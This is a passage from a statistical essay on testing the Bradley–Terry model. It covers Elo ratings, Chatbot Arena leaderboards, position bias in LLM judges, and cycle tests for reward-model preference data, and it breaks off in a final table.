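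The cyclic features do not have this problem, because u_i v_j − u_j v_i changes sign when the players swap places. But a rejection with these features does not imply a cycle. If every v is positive, the log-odds equal

v_i v_j (u_i/v_i − u_j/v_j),

so the favourite is always the item with the larger ratio u/v, and the items have a clear ranking. If every v is the same, the formula is Bradley–Terry itself. Bertrand and colleagues show that contests of this form can be either transitive or cyclic, depending on u and v.

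### Correcting for the number of players

The chi-square approximation assumes many observations per parameter. The StarCraft data have 22,056 players and about 213,500 games in the test half, or roughly ten games per score.

Sur, Chen and Candès (2017) show in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* that the usual test rejects true null hypotheses too often when this ratio is low. They simulated 4,000 observations with 1,200 irrelevant variables and tested the variables one at a time. The 5 percent test rejected 11.1 percent of the time. They prove that the statistic approaches a chi-square variable multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of parameters per observation. The factor is about 1.5 when that number is 0.3, as in the simulation, and correcting for it brought the error rate down to 5.0 percent.

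Tang and colleagues use a factor of 1.25, which raises the 5 percent cutoff from 5.99 to 7.49. Of their eight main data sets, StarCraft has the most parameters per test game, about 0.10. At that ratio, Sur and colleagues' equations give a factor of only about 1.1, so 1.25 leaves some margin.

However, the theorem assumes normally distributed variables and true coefficients of zero, which here would mean that all players are equally strong. Sur and colleagues obtained the same result in simulations with variables equal to 1 or −1, but in a Bradley–Terry regression all but two of the variables are zero in each game. Players also differ greatly in how often they play, and some have only a few games, which the average ratio doesn't show. A parametric bootstrap would set the cutoff more directly.

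### The result on Chatbot Arena

The chatbot data are 1,493,621 Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models. With about 5,800 test votes per score, the correction is unnecessary. The cyclic features give a statistic of 73.1, and Tang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001.

The statistic of 73.1 and the p-value of 0.001 are inconsistent. The probability that 1.25 times a chi-square variable with two degrees of freedom exceeds x is exp(−x/2.5). At 73.1 this is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, and a p-value of 0.001 would correspond to a statistic of only 17.3. At least one of the printed numbers must be wrong, but either would reject Bradley–Terry. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) also rejects the model on a much smaller set of Arena votes, using a test against separate probabilities for each pair.

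### When matchmaking depends on earlier results

Many game servers choose opponents based on players' recent results, which can make the training and test halves dependent. A player who wins a game in the test half may face stronger opponents afterwards, and some of those later games will be in the training half. The features could then contain information about the test results.

Tang and colleagues therefore add a version that uses only the past. It relies on the Elo rating system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. After each game, a player's rating θ changes by

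η × (result − predicted probability of winning),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the learning rate η determines how fast ratings move. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The features for each game are the two players' ratings just before it.

If Bradley–Terry holds with constant scores, the difference between each result and its true probability averages zero given everything that came before, so these ratings cannot predict it. The differences therefore form a martingale difference sequence. For a fixed number of players, the statistic again has approximately a chi-square distribution, even if the server chooses opponents based on past results.

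| Data | Players or items | Games | Statistic, η = 0.01 | Statistic, η = 0.08 | Correlation of opponents' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 184,920 | 11,595,431 | 6,623 | 27,908 | 0.40 |
| Go | 426,105 | 12,876,823 | 52,931 | 117,318 | 0.29 |
| Tennis | 7,245 | 190,230 | 525 | 3,572 | 0.19 |
| Scrabble | 15,374 | 1,542,642 | 175 | 3,059 | 0.57 |
| StarCraft | 22,056 | 427,042 | 5.2 | 261 | 0.46 |
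| Renju, a board game | 5,013 | 124,948 | 3.7 | 227 | 0.36 |
| Hearthstone (types of deck) | 27 | 62,453 | 69,434 | 82,005 | −0.07 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 1,493,621 | 872 | 819 | 0.37 |

At the slower learning rate, StarCraft and Renju have p-values of 0.12 and 0.23. All the other p-values are below 10⁻¹⁰.

The null hypothesis includes constant strengths, so a rejection may mean only that players improved or declined. Tang and colleagues found independent evidence that the order of the chess games matters. They shuffled the games 100 times and recomputed the Elo ratings each time, and the ratings from the real order were a clear outlier (p = 0.01).

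The p-values are also unreliable when there are many players with few games each. Because the fitted scores reproduce each player's total wins, a player who does better than expected early must do worse than expected later. A high running rating then predicts worse results than expected, so the features seem useful even when Bradley–Terry is true. For 5,000 equally strong players with 50 games each, a rough calculation gives a statistic in the thousands. Differences in strength weaken the effect, but it could still account for much of the statistic of 227 for Renju, where players average 50 games each.

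The Hearthstone figures have a different problem. Equal scores give a log-likelihood of −log 2 per game, so the statistic for 62,453 games can be at most about 86,600. A value of 82,005 would mean two features predict nearly every game correctly, which is not credible for a card game with shuffled decks. Most likely, the file lists each matchup's results in blocks, so a run of wins predicts another win.

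Neither problem is likely to affect the Arena result much. Each chatbot appears in about 23,000 votes on average, so the bias from estimating the scores is negligible. Per vote, the statistic of 872 is about six times the 73.1 from the cyclic features. Changes over time therefore seem to be a larger source of misfit on Arena than the departures those features capture. The data don't show whether the chatbots changed or the visitors and their prompts did.

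### Statistical and practical significance

The Arena rejection is very strong evidence of a departure, but the departure detected is very small. A statistic of 73.1 on about 747,000 test votes corresponds to a gain in log-likelihood of 0.00005 per vote. For nearly even contests, correcting every probability by half a percentage point would give the same gain. Tests using other features might detect larger departures.

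Statisticians noticed this problem long before data sets were this large. In 1938 Joseph Berkson remarked that a chi-square test will reject the normal curve for any real measurements if there are enough of them, for example 200,000 (quoted in Lindsay and Liu, 2009, *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*). In 1954 Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann suggested testing a wider null hypothesis that includes every distribution within a chosen distance of the model. The analyst must then decide how large a departure matters.

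Lindsay and Liu instead propose reporting a "credibility index", the number of observations at which a test would reject the model half the time. In their example, a test on the blood pressures of 1,239 women rejects a normal distribution with a p-value of 0.0016. The index is 315, so a test on a much smaller sample would usually not reject normality.

For the Arena votes, the index is about 70,000 test votes if the cyclic features have already been learned from the other half. By this test, Bradley–Terry therefore describes a few thousand votes well. Lindsay and Liu emphasize that the index depends on the test, so it should come from a test sensitive to the failures that matter for the application.

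Prediction accuracy is another measure of practical significance. Tang and colleagues compare rating systems by log-loss, the average of −log(predicted probability of the actual result), where lower is better. On the Arena votes, Elo, whose model the test rejects, has a log-loss of 0.6607, slightly better than the 0.6611 of a richer model with more freedom to fit the departures. Guessing one half every time would give 0.6931.

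### Why sparse data favour the simple model

Tang and colleagues split a rating system's log-loss into two parts. The misspecification error is the log-loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight, after seeing all the games. The regret is the additional loss from learning those parameters during play. A richer model has a smaller misspecification error but usually a larger regret, because it has more parameters to learn.

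A standard approximation is that estimating one more parameter from T games raises the expected log-loss on new games by about 1/(2T). Giving each player a second parameter would therefore raise the loss by about 0.008 per game for the chess players in the table, but by only 0.00004 per vote for the chatbots. The richer model predicts better only if the second parameter reduces the misspecification error by more than this increase.

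They compare Elo with two richer systems. Elo2k gives each player two lists of k numbers and combines them like u and v above. The pairwise system estimates a separate win rate for every pair, so it has N(N − 1)/2 parameters for N players. Each estimate starts from five imaginary wins for each side.

In simulations of 100,000 games, with win probabilities that satisfied SST or WST but not Bradley–Terry, Elo predicted better than the richer systems when there were 1,000 players, but they could eventually overtake it when there were 100. Real Go games showed the same pattern. Elo had a lower loss than Elo2k throughout the full data, which have about 30 games per player. When Tang and colleagues kept only the 480 most active players, who each had over 1,000 games, Elo2k had the lower loss by the end.

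The Arena data are even denser, with about 11,600 votes per chatbot, but Elo2k has no advantage there. The best Elo2k fit in hindsight is hardly better than the best Bradley–Terry fit, so the reason is that there is little misspecification error to remove, not that estimation error is large.

Tang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for Elo's performance. Each Elo update is a step of online gradient descent, moving the ratings in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss on the latest game. Because the loss is convex in the ratings, a general theorem limits the average regret to a constant times √(N/T), even if Bradley–Terry is false and strengths change. The theorem does not cover Elo2k because its loss is not convex.

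The theorem is too weak to explain the observed differences. With the constants that Tang and colleagues suggest, the bound on average regret is about 21√(N/T). The bound is 0.20 for the Arena votes, where the two models differ by only 0.0004. For chess it is 2.7, so Elo could satisfy the bound even if it predicted far worse than a coin flip.

The comparison also depends on how one fits the richer model. Lee and Chen's low-rank model beat Bradley–Terry on StarCraft, but Elo beats Elo2k on the StarCraft data here. Lee and Chen had far fewer players and fitted all the games together instead of updating after each one. Elo ratings can also follow changes in strength, unlike the fixed scores in their comparison. Elo's success against Elo2k therefore does not show that richer models are useless for sparse data.

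### When uneven matching gives the wrong order

A system can predict the games that were played well and still rank the players incorrectly. In the simulations, the share of pairs that a system put in the wrong order rose and fell with its log-loss, but the players were matched at random.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain what a Bradley–Terry fit estimates when the model is false. With unlimited data, the fit minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the true and fitted win probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores therefore depend on the schedule when the model is false.

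Tang and colleagues prove that this does no harm to the order under SST if the matching is random. Suppose that i meets j with a frequency proportional to q_i q_j, where q_i measures how often player i plays. At the best fit, each player's average win probability equals its fitted average:

Σ_j q_j p_ij = Σ_j q_j σ(θ_i − θ_j),

where σ is the logistic function. The right-hand side depends on i only through θ_i and increases with it, so the scores rank the players by their average win probability against a common mix of opponents. Under SST, a stronger player does at least as well against every opponent, so this average gives the correct order. Under WST it may not, as the earlier example of the Bradley–Terry fit that ranked B above A showed.

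Most real matching is not random in this way. Random matching would make opponents' scores uncorrelated, but they are positively correlated in every data set except Hearthstone (last column of the table). On Arena the correlation is 0.37, so strong chatbots tend to meet other strong chatbots.

Tang and colleagues show what can go wrong with five players, numbered from strongest to weakest. The win probabilities satisfy SST:

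| | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | vs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Player 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Player 3 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Player 4 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Player 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Only four pairs of players meet, and each pair meets equally often: 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, and 3 and 5. The Bradley–Terry scores for players 1 to 5 are then 5.48, 0.89, 4.60, 0.04 and 0. With these scores, the model gives player 2 a 2 percent chance of beating player 3, although the true probability is 60 percent.

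The error arises because player 3's only opponent is player 5, whom it almost always beats. Player 2 is linked to player 5 through player 4, who is only slightly better than player 5. Player 2 has a 99 percent chance of beating player 5, but Bradley–Terry adds the log-odds along this path and estimates that player 2 is also only slightly better than player 5.

More data would not reveal the mistake. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games and computed 90 percent bootstrap intervals for the scores, which were 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3. These intervals measure only the uncertainty due to the limited number of games, not the error from applying the model to pairs that never met.

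A test of fit would not help either, because the four observed pairs form a tree, and the model can fit any results on a tree exactly. The wrong order comes entirely from extrapolating to unobserved pairs.

The order can also be wrong when every pair meets. If the same four pairs each play more than about 2.5 times as often as each of the other six, the Bradley–Terry fit still ranks player 3 above player 2. But the comparison graph now contains loops, and with enough games a test of fit will reject the model.

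An analyst can avoid the dependence on matching by choosing a score that gives every pair equal weight. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines several such scores directly from the win probabilities. One is the Borda score, here the average win rate. The five players score 0.99, 0.575, 0.50, 0.305 and 0.13, which puts them in the correct order. Another is the score part of the Hodge decomposition, computed over all pairs.

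Frauen and colleagues estimate the win probabilities with machine learning, optionally using a language model's judgments of the answers, and then correct the resulting bias. Their confidence intervals are valid even if Bradley–Terry is false, but every pair must have some chance of being compared for every prompt. The method therefore cannot recover the missing probabilities in the four-pair example.

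## Chatbot leaderboards: what to test and what a rejection changes

The regression behind a chatbot leaderboard now includes terms for writing style and the circumstances of the vote as well as a score for each model, and it gives some votes more weight than others. A test of the plain Bradley–Terry model can therefore reject that model because of effects the leaderboard already corrects for.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

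According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the visitor cast it before seeing the models' names. Each vote is one row of the logistic regression described earlier, with the left-hand model coded +1 and the right-hand model −1.

Bradley–Terry assigns no probability to a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) identifies handling ties as a key challenge. An analyst can drop ties, count each as half a win for each side, or extend the model to include them.

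Counting ties as half wins makes the usual tests reject too rarely. If a third of the votes between two equally good models are ties, the variance of a single result falls from 1/4 to 1/6. Pearson's statistic then averages two thirds of its degrees of freedom when the model is true. Makur and Singh's statistic T is also too small, because its correction Z(Z − 1) is valid only when every result is 0 or 1. Replacing Z(Z − 1) with Z² minus the sum of the squared results fixes this.

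Votes for "both are bad" need the same care. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of released votes on 53 models, codes a tie as 0.5 but "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. If the 0 is counted as a loss for the model listed first in each row, first-listed models will seem to lose too often, and a test will find a position effect that comes from the coding rather than from voters' choices.

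For style, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add terms to the regression:

log-odds that the left answer wins = w_left − w_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

The z's compare the two answers' length and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The length term starts from the difference in length divided by the sum. This ratio is about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. Length had by far the largest effect. Adding the style terms moved GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models of 2024 and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues caution that length may be correlated with real quality, in which case the adjustment also removes some of the effect of quality.

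A table of raw win rates averages over answers of different lengths, so rejecting Bradley–Terry on that table does not imply that the style-adjusted model is wrong. To test the adjusted model, the analyst must keep the style terms in both the null and alternative hypotheses.

Arena's sampling is also uneven, because it shows new and leading models more often. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (July 2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. That same month, Arena began to weight each battle inversely to how often that pair of models appears, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. If one pair has 50 votes and another has 1,000, each vote on the first pair counts 20 times as much as a vote on the second. The weights make the scores noisier, so Arena reports wider confidence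 intervals.

Arena's policy states that this weighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the scores approach the true values even without weights. When the model is false, there are no true scores against which to measure bias, but the weights still stop the scores from depending on how often Arena matches each pair. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) defines the score in terms of the average loss over a given distribution of battles, and the weights fix that distribution.

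However, weights cannot make up for missing comparisons. A model that Arena retired in 2024 has no votes against one released in 2026, so the regression links them only through chains of other models. Such indirect links produced the wrong order in the earlier five-player example. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) finds that Arena retired many models without notice and that this made the rankings less reliable.

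### Repeated splits of the LMSYS votes

Makur and Singh applied their split test to votes from LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena. They sorted the models by how often they appeared and tested the top 5, the top 7 and so on up to the top 21. For each group, they randomly divided the votes into two halves many times.

About 10 percent of the splits gave a T above the cutoff for small groups of models, compared with about 60 percent for 21 models. The Gaussian link function gave a similar pattern. Makur and Singh interpret the 60 percent as an estimate of the test's power, and as a 40 percent chance that the data lie within normal statistical variation from Bradley–Terry. They suggest that groups of about nine models are small enough to fit well.

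The share of splits that reject the model measures how much the test result depends on how the analyst divides one set of votes. It is not the probability that the model is true or false. It would estimate the test's power if each split used new votes, but all the splits here reuse the same ones. If an unusual run of votes has distorted a pair's win rate, the distortion stays in the data however the analyst divides them.

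The share still provides some evidence against the model. When Bradley–Terry is true, each split has about a 5 percent chance of rejecting it, so the share averages about 5 percent over many data sets. A share of 60 percent or more can therefore occur in at most about 5/60, or 8.3 percent, of data sets, however the splits depend on one another. This bound alone does not make the result for 21 models significant at the 5 percent level. Simulating the whole procedure, including the repeated splits, would give an exact cutoff for the share and probably a smaller p-value.

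The rise from 10 to 60 percent also does not show that larger groups fit worse. If the typical error per pair stays the same, adding models increases the signal in T faster than the noise, provided that votes per pair do not fall too quickly. The same small misfit could therefore go undetected among nine models but cause a rejection among 21. With more votes, the groups of nine might also be rejected, so nine is not a natural limit on how many models Bradley–Terry can describe.

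### How a position effect causes a rejection

Makur and Singh kept the order of the answers, so "i against j" means that model i gave the first answer. Tang and colleagues, who tested seven games and the Arena votes, randomly swapped the order before testing. A preference for the first answer can therefore cause a rejection in Makur and Singh's test but not in Tang and colleagues' test.

Suppose three chatbots have strengths in the ratio 9:6:4, and appearing first adds five percentage points to a model's chance of winning.

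| Pair | Stronger model wins when first | Stronger model wins when second | Average | p_ij + p_ji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0.600 | 1.10 |
| B and C | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0.600 | 1.10 |
| A and C | 0.742 | 0.642 | 0.692 | 1.10 |

The averages satisfy Bradley–Terry exactly, and therefore SST, since the odds of 3 to 2 and 3 to 2 multiply to 9 to 4. But p_AB, the chance that A wins when A comes first, is 0.65, and p_BA, the chance that B wins when B comes first, is 0.45. These add up to 1.10, while any score model makes them add up to 1. Raising A's score increases p_AB and lowers p_BA by the same amount, so no choice of scores can remove the excess of 0.10.

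A smaller effect would be enough to explain the LMSYS result. By a rough calculation for 21 nearly equal models with 100 votes for each order of each pair, a first-position advantage of just under three percentage points would make the split test reject in about 60 percent of data sets. This would happen even if the order-averaged preferences fit Bradley–Terry perfectly. We can't tell from the published result whether the LMSYS voters favored the first position. Pooling the two orders of each pair and repeating the test would show whether position was the cause.

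Arena has since found a position effect in some of its own votes. In March 2026 it began to turn 10 percent of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two random models. Voters in these battles favoured the left-hand answer, as well as models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation. In May 2026 Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. Because the left-hand model is always coded +1, the coefficient on a column equal to 1 for every such battle estimates the left side's advantage in log-odds.

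If each model appears on the left half the time, a constant position effect helps all models equally and hardly changes their ranking. The company effect does not cancel, so without a correction it would raise the scores of companies whose models visitors already use most in direct chat.

### Cycles and position bias in judge models

Many benchmarks replace human voters with a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which the judge compares each model's answers with those of the same baseline model. They used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, both now several generations old, showed them each pair of answers in both orders, and averaged the results.

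One measure is the percentage of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models form a cycle. Another, soft non-transitivity deviation, is calculated by predicting each of the three win rates from the other two with the Bradley–Terry formula and averaging the discrepancies. Despite its name, it measures departure from Bradley–Terry, not from transitivity. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.90. These preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but the deviation is positive because the Bradley–Terry formula gives 0.988 for A over C.

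| Models compared | Cycles, GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between A and B and between B and C | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Clear gap only between A and B | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Clear gap only between B and C | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

If coin flips decided the three comparisons, the results would form a cycle 25 percent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles is close to chance. On over 96 percent of instructions, its preference in at least one of the three comparisons changed with the order of the answers.

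Position bias can produce cycles even if the judge has no cyclic preferences. If a judge always picks the first answer and the order is assigned at random, the winner of each comparison is random too. Running each comparison in both orders turns these random wins into ties. For GPT-4-Turbo, this reduced cycles by 17 to 44 percent compared with random order. But some cycles remained on instructions where order never changed the judge's preference, so position bias was not the only cause. Prompting the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

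Averaged over all instructions, the preferences among 20 models contained no cycles. Xu and colleagues give an example of a violation milder than a cycle. GPT-4-Turbo as a contestant is even with GPT-4o, GPT-4o beats Claude 3 Opus at a rate of 0.68, and GPT-4-Turbo beats Claude 3 Opus at 0.72, where Bradley–Terry predicts 0.68. SST also fails if the first two models are exactly even, because it requires them to do equally well against the third, but it holds if GPT-4-Turbo is even slightly ahead. With the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, each rate has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, so a four-point gap is weak evidence of either violation.

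Xu and colleagues ranked the models by win rate, using each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, and the rankings differed. Only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists, and two lists agreed on 61 percent of positions on average. Under SST, exact win rates against any baseline would give the same order, apart from ties. But the disagreement reflects both violations of SST and sampling error, which easily swaps models of similar strength. Simulating win rates from fitted Bradley–Terry scores would show how much disagreement to expect from sampling error alone.

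Comparing every pair of models in a round robin and fitting Bradley–Terry gave a ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's than comparing each model with a fixed baseline. After adjustment for length, the fixed-baseline ranking ordered 17 of the 190 pairs of models differently from Arena, and the round-robin ranking 13. These counts follow from the reported Kendall correlations of 82.1 and 86.3 percent. The round robin used about ten times as many judgments, so the improvement may come partly from the extra data.

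Position bias remains common in newer tests of judge models. In the 27 sets of judgments examined in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the order of the answers decided between 8 and 84 percent of the choices, with a median of 40 percent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the first answer won the majority on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini. The GPT-4.1-mini result is compatible with no overall bias.

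A common remedy is to ask in both orders and keep the preference only if the answers agree. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) does this and picks a winner at random when they disagree. This restores order symmetry, but it can create a different violation of Bradley–Terry. Suppose that order decides 40 percent of comparisons, and that in the rest A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.80 and A beats C with probability 0.941, as Bradley–Terry requires. Adding the random winners changes these rates to 0.68, 0.68 and 0.765, but Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C with probability 0.819 when the first two rates are 0.68. As in the earlier example of voters who click at random, the ranking is still correct and only the link function is wrong.

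### A checking procedure

An analyst can check a leaderboard in five steps.

1. **Test order symmetry.** Add a constant column to the regression and test whether its coefficient is zero. Among evenly matched models, 10,000 decisive votes measure the first answer's win rate with a standard error of only half a percentage point. If there is an effect, keep the term. For a judge model, also ask in both orders and count how often the verdict changes.
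2. **Test the fit on well-compared pairs.** Pool the two orders, choose pairs by their number of votes and not by their results, and apply a chi-square test or one of the tests for many items. If the same voters or tasks contribute to several pairs, set the cutoff by a method that preserves this dependence.
3. **Find the worst-fitting pairs.** Divide each pair's excess of actual over expected wins by its standard deviation, √(k p(1 − p)). Among the 210 pairs of 21 models, chance alone puts about ten beyond two standard deviations. Allowing for 210 tests raises the cutoff to about 3.7, which for a nearly even pair with 500 votes is a gap of eight percentage points.
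4. **Refit in other ways.** Use a Gaussian link function, then rank the models by their average win rate with equal weight on every opponent. Large discrepancies in a few pairs are a reason to publish those head-to-head results next to the scores.
5. **See whether ranks move.** Compare any changes with the uncertainty in the original ranks.

Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each chatbot. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of chatbots whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other chatbots whose upper limits exceed its lower limit. A refit that moves a chatbot within its spread does not change any conclusion the votes could support. The spread reflects random variation in the votes but not error from a wrong statistical model, so the refits are still necessary.

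### DashArena

*DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) applies several of these checks to a benchmark for generating interactive data dashboards. A judge model made 3,325 usable comparisons among dashboards generated by seven language models and a set made by humans, across 120 tasks.

The judge was trained on each example in both orders. On 99 test pairs, it gave the same verdict after a swap 93.9 percent of the time, and the dashboard shown first won 51.0 percent of comparisons. Without the swapped training examples, the figures were 83.8 and 42.9 percent. Even with them, about 6 percent of the verdicts depended on order, although the win rate was close to 50 percent. Biases in opposite directions on different pairs can cancel in the overall win rate.

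Bradley–Terry, Thurstone's model and average win rates all ranked the eight systems in the same order. Each of the 28 pairs of systems could be compared on all 120 tasks, and 99 percent of these 3,360 comparisons were usable. When pairs are compared almost equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks systems almost exactly by average win rate whether or not the model fits the data, so this agreement was almost guaranteed. Comparing the rankings is much more informative on a platform such as Arena, where some pairs have many more votes than others.

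The ranking was less stable when the tasks or the judge changed. Giving every topic equal weight swapped two systems with overlapping confidence intervals. Removing one topic at a time never moved a system by more than two places. On a separate sample of 560 pairs, replacing the judge with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reversed the order of two of the 28 pairs of systems. The choice of judge therefore affected the ranking more than the choice of link function did. Wang and Deng compute confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, which is right because all eight systems worked on the same tasks.

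### How few votes can change the leader

A ranking can be fragile even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. Oyarhoseini and colleagues estimate each vote's influence, or how much the fitted scores would change if that vote were weighted slightly more or less. They then remove or reverse the most influential votes until the top model changes, and refit the scores to confirm the change.

| Data | Votes | Removals needed | Reversals needed |
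|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-55K | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |

Reversing three votes is enough to change the leader on Arena-55K because the top two models are nearly tied. The average model has about 1,800 votes, which gives its score a standard error of roughly 0.05 in log-odds. Reversing one vote between two such models changes their gap by only about 0.004. The result therefore shows that the votes do not determine which model leads, and is not evidence that the Bradley–Terry model fits poorly.

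Oyarhoseini and colleagues also apply a stricter criterion, under which the lower-ranked model must overtake the other by enough that their confidence intervals don't overlap. Meeting this criterion takes 13 times as many changes on average. Changing up to 30 votes at random, the most they tried, barely affected the ranking, so the small numbers in the table matter mainly if someone can choose which votes to manipulate.

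Close scores also make rankings sensitive to small misfits. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, note that Arena's first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58 percent of the time. If the scores between them are evenly spaced, each model beats the next with probability 0.504, and it would take more than 100,000 direct votes to establish which of two neighbours is better. Most pairs have tens to hundreds of votes. An error of one percentage point in a model's average win rate, whether from misfit or chance, would shift its rank by about two places.

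Hays and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena. One copy ranked several places above the other, although their confidence intervals overlapped. Identical models have the same true score, so this gap was due to chance, and a shift of a few places after a change of link function is no larger.

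## Reward models: testing when each pair of responses is judged once

A leaderboard collects many votes on the same few chatbots, whereas the data for training a reward model usually contain one judgment of one pair of responses for each of many thousands of prompts. Such training data can show that a network predicts badly, but not that the preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model.

### How much each prompt can test

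A reward model assumes that, for a prompt x and two responses y and y′,

log-odds that an annotator prefers y to y′ = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

This is Bradley–Terry with a separate set of scores for each prompt. Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward network, makes the same assumption, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

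Because each prompt has its own scores, results for different prompts do not constrain one another. Within a prompt, M compared pairs that connect K responses leave M − (K − 1) degrees of freedom. Three fully compared responses leave one degree of freedom, and four leave three. Two responses leave none, so a dataset with two responses per prompt has none, however many prompts it contains.

A network shares its weights across prompts, so it may fail to fit all the pairs at once even if a suitable reward function exists. That failure would be evidence only against the network.

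Most public data sets cannot reveal a cycle:

| Data | Responses per prompt | Source of the comparisons | Can a cycle appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | One choice by an annotator | No, there is only one pair |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | Ratings by several people | No, there is only one pair |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | Ratings by a language model | No, ratings put the responses in order |
| SHP | Several | Vote totals on Reddit | No, totals put the responses in order |
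| MT-Bench, human votes | 6 | Separate votes on pairs | Yes |

Asking one annotator to rank the responses does not help test the model. A ranking of four responses implies six comparisons and nominally three degrees of freedom, but it cannot contain a cycle. If an analyst treats the six comparisons as independent, Bradley–Terry will fit too well, as in the coffee data. Developers also discard information that could be useful for testing when they follow the usual practice, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), of reducing ratings and rankings to one chosen and one rejected response.

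Some developers remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that corrects or down-weights comparisons that form cycles contradicting a trusted reward model. A low rate of cycles in data filtered this way would not be evidence that the annotators' preferences were transitive.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry holds if, for each prompt, the data-generating process draws the chosen and rejected responses independently. They suggest testing this independence, which requires no loops, though they expect the test to be difficult for text. They also warn that Bradley–Terry may be wrong when someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

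However, rejecting this independence does not reject Bradley–Terry, because data can satisfy the model without it. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and annotators choose A 80 percent of the time. A reward difference of 1.39 fits these data exactly, but the chosen response determines which one was rejected, so the two are completely dependent.

Three different questions about a reward model need different data:

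| Question | Check | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Can any reward function fit the preferences? | Count cyclic triples | Three responses per prompt, with different people judging the pairs |
| Does the logistic curve turn reward differences into the right probabilities? | Compare reward margins with how often people agree | Preferably several labels per pair |
| Has the network learned the preferences? | Compare its predictions with those of a more general model | Pairs not used in training |

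### Counting cycles among single labels

One label per pair is enough for a weak test if each prompt has three responses. Suppose independent labels decide the three comparisons among A, B and C. The probability of a cycle is

p_AB p_BC p_CA + p_BA p_CB p_AC.

Write p_AB = ½ + x, p_BC = ½ + y and p_AC = ½ + z. The expression then simplifies to

¼ + xy − z(x + y).

We can name the responses so that neither x nor y is negative. Under MST, z is at least the smaller of x and y, so z(x + y) is at least the smaller times the larger, which is xy. The probability of a cycle is therefore at most ¼. The same limit holds under SST and Bradley–Terry, which both imply MST. WST requires only that z is not negative, so the probability can be as high as ¼ + xy, which is at most ½. It reaches ½ when A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C half the time.

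This leads to a test with four steps:

1. Choose three responses to each prompt before collecting any labels.
2. Have a different, randomly chosen person judge each of the three pairs, with the responses in random order.
3. Count the prompts whose three labels form a cycle.
4. Reject MST, and therefore also SST and Bradley–Terry, if the count exceeds the 95th percentile of a binomial distribution with probability one quarter.

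With 1,000 prompts, the cutoff is about 273 cycles. This binomial cutoff is valid even if cycle probabilities vary widely across prompts, as long as none exceeds one quarter. If annotators judge more than three responses per prompt, the triples overlap, so the analyst should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts.

The test has low power because many violations produce few cycles. The rates below are for the running example, where p_AB is 0.80 and p_BC is 0.667.

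| p_AC | Strongest condition that holds | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.889 | Bradley–Terry | 11.9% |
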